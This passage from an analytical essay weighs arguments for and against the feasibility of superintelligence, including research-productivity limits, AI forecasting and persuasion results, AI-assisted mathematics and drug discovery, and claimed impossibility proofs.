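Training neural networks, unlike having children, has so far been an extendible method, since developers have repeatedly got better models by using more computing power, more data and better techniques. The argument depends on this improvement continuing past the human level, which is the point in dispute.

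Chalmers adds a premise, the proportionality thesis, to get from slightly superhuman AI to a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if every generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations.

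In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that such growth is unlikely. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that rapid growth would then continue. Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when researchers hadn't yet used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the difference in ability was small.

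His main reason to expect a slowdown is that research has become less productive. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

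A single bottleneck can also limit a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole computation can never run more than ten times as fast. Chip designers are also running into physical limits, such as overheating and the size of atoms. Large increases in computing power have led to only modest gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

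The effect of diminishing returns depends on how the gains shrink. Suppose the first generation of AI again improves on its predecessor by 10%, but each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before: 9%, 8.1% and so on. Intelligence then always stays below 2.7 times its starting level. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence has no ceiling but takes more than 600 generations to double.

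The best reply to Thorstad is that machines could become superintelligent without explosive growth, as long as they get far enough past people before growth stops. Chess programs did this under the conditions he describes. Their computing power grew exponentially while their ratings rose roughly in a straight line, and they ended up hundreds of points above the world champion. Whether gains look linear also depends on the scale. If a program gained 400 Elo points every decade, its odds against a fixed opponent would grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade.

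An advocate can add that AI systems could do the research themselves, and that people could run as many copies as they had chips for. Thorstad accepts that machines have some advantages as researchers, but argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of machine researchers would grow faster than the remaining ideas got harder to find, which nobody has yet been able to measure over many generations of AI. His paper makes a strong case against being confident that superintelligence will arrive within months of human-level AI, but a much weaker case that superintelligence is infeasible. He says that his reasons don't make even explosive growth physically impossible.

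### Forecasting and persuasion

Some sceptics have named tasks at which they expect machines to have little room to surpass humans, which makes their view easier to test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out predictions to show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes the passage.

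They reasoned that tasks like these have a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the world, and that people are already close to that limit. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score. In one common version, it runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 on average, however intelligent the forecaster is.

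But some of the apparent randomness may come from forecasters' ignorance. A better-informed forecaster who could sort the same events into those with a 95% chance and those with a 5% chance would lower the average score to about 0.1. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists learned which measurements mattered.

Kaj Sotala also argues, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't show that people are close to them. In a large forecasting project, the best participants, called superforecasters, had an average Brier score of 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others (lower is better). They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most forecasters therefore had room to improve, though the superforecasters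 could still have been near the limit. Sotala suggests that machines could predict better than people because people's mental simulations seem to handle only about three causes at a time.

AI has become better at forecasting since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were about 20% behind superforecasters. The institute's straight-line projection was that the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027.

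An AI system has also won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to anyone. This counts against the prediction but doesn't disprove it. The questions aren't all geopolitical, most entrants compete alone, and the winner of a single tournament is usually lucky as well as good. The win is less likely to be pure luck because another AI system, from the British company Mantic, had already come eighth in the summer 2025 cup. A fairer test would run for several seasons and compare AI systems with teams of trained forecasters using simple software.

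The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

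This shows that there is room above human ability in persuasion by text, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. They had already argued that we can learn little about that from tests involving small charitable donations, because people often give to charity willingly. Changing one's opinion on a political issue needn't go against one's interests either. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, suggested that getting people to act against their interests might be harder because people who notice someone working against their goals start to analyse what is happening and adapt.

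*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. It is hard to establish how much the chatbots contributed, and these cases include no comparison with trained human persuaders. So this half of the prediction remains largely untested, partly because researchers could not ethically run an experiment that involved persuading people to seriously harm themselves.

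In these experiments, the AI seems to have won mainly by producing more information faster, not by finding arguments that people couldn't have thought of. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. The AI's speed and volume would still be very useful to someone trying to persuade a million people.

### Results nobody had reached before

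Narayanan and Kapoor also attribute machines' lead at chess to speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that speed wasn't what held people back in predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had been stuck at around 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. But the earlier methods were computer programs too, so this partly compares two generations of software. Mathematics is a better test, because a machine can prove something that no person has.

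*AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions one such result, OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In a September 2026 test by Epoch AI, models solved open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The following month, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

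Mathematicians have to check that such a result is both correct and new. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That leaves very little room for faulty reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The release includes a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and specialists need to check that proof carefully.

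Novelty is harder to check by computer. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. His site had listed the problems as "open" because he didn't know of any solutions.

A correct new proof shows that a machine has done something no person had done, but not that no person could have done it. Some of Erdős's problems had stayed open because few people had tried them, and a mathematician might have solved them with a month's work. Proving a conjecture that many experts had worked on for decades is much better evidence of ability above the human level. An outside test on a fixed list of problems is also better evidence than a developer's own selection, because it counts the failures.

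Even so, models have started to add to human knowledge, at least in mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models must stop improving once they have learned what people know. Mathematics may be unusually favourable, though, because a computer can check a proof without experiments in the outside world, much as AlphaZero could test a chess move by continuing the game.

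## Would greater intelligence be enough to cure most diseases?

Medicine is a harder test than mathematics of what greater intelligence can do, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody can be sure that a drug cures people without giving it to some. Do past cures show that a superintelligence, if one existed, could produce many more?

Past cures are better evidence that greater intelligence could cure most diseases than that people can build a superintelligence. Past and future cures have much in common, since both usually come from finding out how a disease works and interfering with it. But researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the diseases that remain are probably harder to cure on average. For example, knowing that vitamin C cures scurvy doesn't help anyone judge how hard it will be to cure Alzheimer's disease.

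### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known argument that AI could cure most diseases is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could plan experiments and carry them out by controlling lab robots or telling people what to do. He expects it to achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in the next 50 to 100. As Niko McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, the predicted results include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

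The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. With many more talented researchers, these discoveries would come at least ten times as often.
3. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them.
4. So AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

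Amodei gives several reasons for step 2. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and some came from small projects that few people thought promising. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets more money and better students, which make another more likely. The second depends on the example. Amodei says that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But they spent much of that time finding out what it was. Researchers noticed odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987, nobody showed by experiment that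 these were part of an immune system until 2007, and researchers found an essential component only in 2011. A cleverer biologist might have run the right experiments sooner, but probably couldn't have worked out how to edit genes from the sequences alone, without experiments.

Step 3 matters just as much. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and start to come ten times as fast, while everything else continues at its old pace. If the two halves simply add up, biology moves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years of progress, just inside Amodei's range. But suppose each advance needs a discovery and then an equally long period of slower work. Twenty years of progress would then take eleven years, one for the discoveries and ten for the rest, so ten years would bring only about 18. CRISPR fits the second case fairly well. Researchers showed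 how to aim it at a chosen piece of DNA in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it, for two inherited blood disorders, in late 2023.

Amodei acknowledges most of these limits. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. Biological data are noisy, and the body's chemistry is so interconnected that the effect of changing one part is hard to predict. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments a certain number of times to learn things they can't deduce. But he thinks AI would, over time, find ways around many of these obstacles, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

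Because life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, Amodei suggests that it could double again, though he admits that nobody could confirm this within ten years. He accepts that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing diseases, but expects science to find a way to continue the trend. I think the difference is too large for the trend to be strong evidence for his prediction. If one child in three dies at the age of one and everybody else lives to 60, life expectancy is about 40. If those children also lived to 60, life expectancy would rise to 60 without adults living any longer, and that gain could not be repeated.

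### What Hassabis has said

Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. He told *60 Minutes*, "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help ..." AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future* dates the interview to 20 April 2025. The Center for Humane Technology's *why superintelligence wont cure cancer* also quotes this sentence. A LessWrong post, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, quotes him as continuing, "Maybe within the next decade or so. I don't see why not."

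Two days after the interview he wrote on X that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*. The headline omits both "perhaps" and "one day". By May 2026 he had dropped the hedges too. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) quotes him on "our mission to solve all diseases", though a mission is a goal rather than a forecast. Amodei was more definite that August, writing on X that it would "actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", according to the same LessWrong post.

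Hassabis also made a narrower claim in the interview, which is easier to check. CBS News quotes him as saying that designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could "reduce that down from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". Ten years is a common estimate for the whole process, including trials in people. Designing the molecule is only part of that process, so faster design alone can't reduce the ten years to weeks.

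### Can thought replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions just by reading everything scientists have published. He says experiments are also needed, and those on living cells can go no faster than the cells' own processes. Similarly, he argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

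Kelly argues that computer simulations don't offer a way round this, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers have to check in the real world whether they left out something important. A simulation of every molecule in a body would run more slowly than the body.

The blog post *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of Kelly's essay, suggests that a superintelligence could run faster, smaller and better-chosen experiments, and more of them at once, perhaps learning from ten what people would need a thousand to learn. It also points out that people can be slow to use what they already have. The ancient Greeks and Romans, for example, had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people aboard was in 1783.

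The example of balloons supports Amodei's view that some discoveries could be made as soon as someone thinks of them, but it doesn't show how many medical discoveries are like that. The suggestion to run experiments in parallel has been partly tested. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, and drug companies have used similar systems since the 1990s. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, which Thorstad cites as a sign of falling productivity, kept declining during those years. So the number of early experiments was probably not the main bottleneck. Choosing better experiments may matter more, and intelligence should help most with that.

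Kelly accepts that AI will significantly accelerate discovery and denies only that progress will be instant. Amodei also denies this, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". They disagree about how many slow experiments a cure requires, and neither gives a figure.

### What Archimedes lacked

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer, argues that Archimedes was about as able as Einstein but didn't discover relativity because he lacked the knowledge that people built up over the next two thousand years. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence would have the same problem with anything that depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

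Luuk lists four things Archimedes lacked: algebraic notation, calculus, detailed observations of the planets, and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the ether. People got the observations and experimental results by measuring, but they developed the notation and calculus mostly by thinking, so a fast enough thinker could have produced those two without waiting two thousand years. Luuk treats mathematics as an exception to his argument, but it makes up half of his list.

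The argument is stronger for facts that people can learn only by measurement. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, when they had a powerful enough collider. Much of what doctors don't know about the body can probably be learned only by measurement too. But a superintelligence would start from present knowledge, which may be much closer to a cure for a given disease than Archimedes's knowledge was to Einstein's.

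Luuk also tries to put a limit on how much intelligence helps. In his model, a researcher tests one idea at a time. With probability β the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share *r* of ideas work. The chance that the next test succeeds is therefore

*p* = β + (1 − β)*r*.

Luuk gives an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1 and a superintelligence a β of 0.9. If one idea in ten works, their chances of success are 0.19 and 0.91, so the superintelligence makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. The ratio rises as good ideas get rarer, but it never exceeds 9 (0.9/0.1).

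This limit depends on the value of β that Luuk chose for people. If an ordinary researcher picked the best idea only once in a thousand tries, the limit would be 900. Luuk says that his simulations illustrate the argument and aren't an empirical model. The more robust point is that each test takes the same time no matter who chose it. When he made tests take 100 times as long, even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed about 95 times as long to finish.

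### A drug that takes ten years

The time needed for trials can limit how much greater intelligence speeds up drug development. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of discovery and laboratory work and six years of trials in people. These are round numbers, and real drugs vary a lot. If a superintelligence could do the discovery and laboratory work instantly, the drug would still take six years.

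The result changes if the superintelligence also picks better drugs. Suppose developers start trials of 100 candidates at once and one in ten succeeds, close to the historical average. Each row of the table adds one improvement to those in the rows above.

| Improvement | Years until the drugs are ready | Successful drugs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Discovery takes no time | 6 | 10 |
| Half of the candidates succeed | 6 | 50 |
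| Ten times as many trials run at once | 6 | 500 |
| Trials take one year | 1 | 500 |

Instant discovery alone is one of the less valuable improvements. Raising the success rate gives five times as many drugs from the same number of trials. Running more trials at once also helps, but a thousand trials need ten times as many patients, doctors and hospitals as a hundred, and a superintelligence can't supply those by thought alone.

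Running trials side by side also doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. If researchers need three rounds of trials to understand a disease well enough to cure it, the trials take 18 years if each round lasts six years, and three years if each lasts one. Amodei expects that "a few tries" will be enough and that a drug could get through the whole process in about a year, and his timetable depends on both assumptions.

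His case for shorter trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need large trials to tell its effect from chance. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

*n* = 16/*d*²,

where *n* is the number of patients in each group and *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal spread among patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug, with a *d* of 0.2, needs 400 patients in each group. One that works four times as well needs 25. Small trials are quicker to fill, though researchers still have to wait for the effect to appear.

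Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised it in December. Manufacturing, testing and review took up almost all of those eleven months. Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months rather than nine. But the trials were unusually quick because the vaccine worked very well and so many people were catching the disease, and earlier research on related viruses had already shown which protein to target. A drug meant to prevent a slow disease might also work very well, but it would have none of the other advantages.

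### What AI has sped up so far

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. According to the LessWrong post, finding one structure used to take an entire PhD and now takes about a minute of computing. Amodei calls this a proof of principle, while admitting that AlphaFold is a narrow tool. AlphaFold is also an example of intelligence building on experiments, since DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 structures worked out in laboratories over half a century.

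Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that sticks to it, but doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help patients or what else the molecule will do in the body. Isomorphic Labs, launched in 2021 to turn predictions of protein shape into drugs, had not tested a drug in people by mid-2026, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Reuters reports that the company had delayed its target for a first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026, partly to spend more time on Isomorphic, according to CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit*. The company has since raised another $5 billion, but NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* notes that its drug candidates still have to be shown to work in human trials.

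A new company has to build its tools first, so this delay isn't strong evidence against AI drug design. Other companies have gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a trial in China published in 2025, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. But only 18 patients took that dose, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer, so the result justifies little more than a larger trial.

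In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its AI software to suggest that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help people with Covid-19. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November, after a trial. Authorisation could come that fast partly because doctors already knew a good deal about the drug's safety. Amodei expects AI to find many overlooked connections like the one between baricitinib and Covid-19.

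The best evidence would be the share of AI-discovered drugs that succeed in trials. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted them in 2024 and found that 21 of 24 had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, 4 out of 10 had passed. Around 30% of all drugs pass phase 2, and at that rate a group of ten would produce four or more successes about 35% of the time by chance. These figures suggest that AI helps design safer molecules, but they don't yet show that it is better at picking ones that work.

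It can also be hard to say how much an AI contributed to a discovery. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a research group replies that it had already spent years collecting evidence about the enzyme and had shared its findings with the model. The model's help could still be very useful, but measuring how much time it saved would require comparing what the group had already concluded with what the model added.

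### Precedents and bottlenecks

Some of Amodei's argument has good precedents. Researchers have cured diseases by finding out how they work, a single tool such as CRISPR has opened the way to many treatments, and trials have finished within a year when a vaccine worked very well. These cases make it reasonable to expect that a superintelligence with laboratories and willing patients would find many cures that people would otherwise find much later or never.

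The claim about speed has no such precedent, because nobody has ever made researchers ten times as able while everything else stayed the same. The closest thing is the large increase in the number of medical researchers since the 1950s, during which each new drug became more expensive to develop. That is discouraging, but adding researchers is different from making them more able.

Whether most diseases could be curable within ten years therefore depends on how long each stage of research takes, how many candidates succeed and how many rounds of trials a cure needs. No list of past cures contains these quantities, but researchers can start measuring them with the AI they already have. If 60 of the next 100 AI-discovered drugs passed phase 2 instead of the usual 30, that would be strong evidence that better design removes one of the main bottlenecks. If AI drugs reached trials sooner but failed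 as often as before, that would support Kelly and Luuk's view.

I don't think intelligence alone would be enough, and the answer probably differs from one disease to another. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so a trial of a preventive drug could outlast Amodei's ten years unless researchers find an early sign that reliably shows whether the drug is working.

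## Can superintelligence be shown to be impossible?

Slow drug trials limit what a superintelligence could do, but they don't show that nobody can build one. Some sceptics argue that nobody can. Several of them rely on comparisons, and we should ask the same four questions about these as about an advocate's comparisons. Others offer something closer to a proof.

### Falling bodies and finite scales

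In an opinion piece for the University of Otago, the information scientist Michael Winikoff (2017) pointed out that people are proof that human-level intelligence is possible, but nothing similar shows that superintelligence is. He compared rising intelligence to the speed of a skydiver, which air resistance limits to a terminal velocity.

This happens because drag grows with the square of her speed while her weight stays the same. She stops accelerating when the two are equal, at a speed of

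*v* = √(2*mg* / *ρCA*),

where *m* is her mass, *g* the strength of gravity, *ρ* the density of the air, *A* the area she presents to it and *C* a number that depends on her shape. For a skydiver lying flat, this is about 55 metres per second.

The comparison with a skydiver holds only if something resists gains in intelligence, and that resistance grows until it matches whatever is driving them. The rising cost of research, which Thorstad describes, could be that resistance. But a skydiver can't increase her weight as she falls, whereas chip companies kept improving their chips for decades by spending more on research.

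Even if intelligence levelled off just as a falling skydiver's speed does, the comparison wouldn't show where the limit is. A large raindrop falls at about 9 metres per second. Felix Baumgartner, who jumped from a balloon in the thin air 39 kilometres up in 2012, reached more than 370. Both falls follow the same law, in which an ordinary skydiver's speed has no special status. The comparison therefore gives no reason to put the limit of intelligence at the human level.

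Winikoff also mentions the speed of light, which does limit every machine, but signals in nerves travel roughly a million times more slowly. He concludes only that intelligence quite possibly has limits, which is reasonable. His claim that experts are generally sceptical of superintelligence has less support. He cites a survey in which AI researchers thought explosive progress after human-level AI was possible but improbable, which is a view about how fast AI would progress.

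Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has no single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

He seems to be right about the animals, but superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. If one student gets higher marks than another in every subject, she is the better student, even if nobody knows how to compare a mark in French with a mark in physics. A superintelligence would be ahead of people in much the same way.

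Kelly's more serious claim is that no single system will ever beat people at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose machine can't outperform specialised ones. He notes that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, yet no one machine beats an average person at everything. But industrial machines are specialised because of their shape. Rebuilding a crane to thread a needle would ruin it as a crane, whereas a computer can switch tasks by running a different program. A superintelligence also only has to beat people, who are generalists too. It could lose to the best chess program and still qualify, and it could run that program whenever it needed to play chess.

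Kelly also argues that intelligence can't grow without limit, since no physical quantity is infinite, and asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. But the existence of a maximum doesn't show how close people are to it. Speed is finite too, and light travels about 25 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. At chess and Go, at least, people turned out to be well below the maximum. Kelly expects minds that exceed ours in many dimensions, so part of his disagreement with advocates is about what to call such minds.

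### Perpetual motion and gold

Centuries of failure do not show that a goal is impossible. By 1850, people had long tried and failed to build perpetual motion machines and to turn other metals into gold. Perpetual motion is impossible, but physicists have since made gold from other metals using nuclear reactions.

A typical perpetual motion machine is a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on one side to give the weights there more leverage, which is supposed to keep the wheel turning. But in a full turn each weight goes down exactly as far as it comes up. It gains *mgh* of energy from gravity on the way down, where *h* is the height of the wheel, and loses the same amount on the way up. No energy is left over to replace what friction removes, so the wheel stops. Adding magnets or water doesn't help, because energy is conserved there too. An inspector can reject a new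 design without finding the particular mistake in it, because conservation of energy applies even to designs that nobody has thought of yet.

The alchemists failed for a narrower reason, which is that chemical reactions can't change an atom's nucleus. A gold atom has 79 protons in its nucleus, and chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons outside it. They involve a few electronvolts per atom, while knocking a proton out of a nucleus usually takes several million, so no furnace or acid could have worked. But in 1941 physicists at Harvard bombarded mercury, which has 80 protons, with fast neutrons and produced radioactive gold. More recently, near-collisions between lead nuclei at CERN's Large Hadron Collider knocked three protons out of some of them. CERN's physicists estimated that this made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. Transmutation is therefore feasible, but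 it isn't a practical way to make money, since these nuclei weighed 29 trillionths of a gram in total.

The failure of every known method shows that something is impossible only if there is also a reason why no other method could work. A chemist in 1850 who said that no chemical process could make gold would have been right, but one who concluded from the same evidence that no process at all could make it would have been wrong, because nuclear reactions can.

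### A proof about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most technical attempt to supply such a reason in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine could think in principle. But they claim to prove that people can't get such a machine by training it on data about human behaviour, because the task is intractable. Roughly, the number of steps required grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. At size 100, a problem that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^30.

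They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people did in them. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, present or future, and a program that would do the job definitely exists. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set a person might show in that situation, and *n* measures how complicated situations can be. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, *ε*(*n*), and her method doesn't have to find such a program every time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable under these generous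 conditions, it must be at least as hard in real life.

Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The argument then goes as follows:

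1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a short program that gets every label right must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since no fast method can do that, Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

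*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the mistake in the second step. Dr Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the puzzle's labels can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Her method might do very well on human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, in which case there would be no contradiction. The proof rules out only a method that can learn every such pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can do that, again on standard assumptions. If the labels came from a good hash function, for example, a learner could study millions of them and still do no better than chance on the next.

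Human behaviour is far more regular than that. People playing chess nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English mostly produce grammatical sentences. The proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people, so Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" and prove that machines can't learn to classify the ImageNet pictures. Machines learned to do that years ago. The same proof would also show that a machine can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

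A problem that is intractable in its hardest case may still be manageable in the case at hand. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* draws this distinction for biology. In standard mathematical models, predicting how any possible protein will fold is intractable, but living things use only a small selection of the possible proteins, and those may be much easier to predict. AlphaFold's success with natural proteins therefore doesn't contradict the intractability result.

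One idea for repairing the proof is that people can follow any procedure they are given, so their behaviour must include patterns that no machine could learn. For instance, someone can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't an interesting failure, because the key was kept out of the training data, and anyone who picks the data to defeat the learner can make learning impossible. A proper repair would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the built-in assumptions of real learning methods, some of which happen to suit the data. For example, networks designed for images learn particularly easily from natural images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved machines can't learn human-level intelligence, not that they can.

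A repaired proof would still be about machines that behave as people do, and a machine could fail Dr Ingenia's test by being better than people at almost everything. In chess, for example, a perfect imitation of human players would include their blunders, and AlphaZero became far better than people without imitating them.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, van Rooij called human-level general AI "impossible". The paper instead uses the term "intractable", but without a link between the puzzle and human behaviour, its proof doesn't establish that either.

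### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith take a different route in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps, which in outline are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive workings in software.
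3. That requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So human-level general AI is impossible, and anything beyond it is too.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two, and averages taken over its past lose information that matters. A conversation is complex in this sense because a remark can depend on something said an hour ago and on what each speaker now wants. They conclude that there is no stable distribution of conversations from which to draw adequate training data. This conflicts with the other proof, in which Dr Ingenia has such a distribution and still fails.

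Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects to the fourth step because Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known type of mathematical model works. They acknowledge this in several places by writing of "known" or "available" models. To prove impossibility, they would have to show that no other type could exist. Rapaport adds that the complex-systems specialists they cite reject the idea that such systems are beyond understanding.

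He also questions whether prediction is necessary. People hold conversations even though they can't predict with any precision what a friend will say next. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it. And an AI system doesn't have to reproduce the brain's workings if it can get similar results another way, just as the Wrights flew without a model that predicted a bird's movements.

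Rapaport sums up the argument as showing practical impossibility "using current mathematical techniques", not logical impossibility. The restriction to current techniques is the stronger criticism. Sceptics don't need to show that superintelligence is logically impossible, since even a perpetual motion machine involves no logical contradiction. To show that human-level AI is infeasible, Landgrebe and Smith need only show that no technique would ever work. But like the chemist in 1850, they have argued only about the techniques people have now.

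### No explosion, or no superintelligence?

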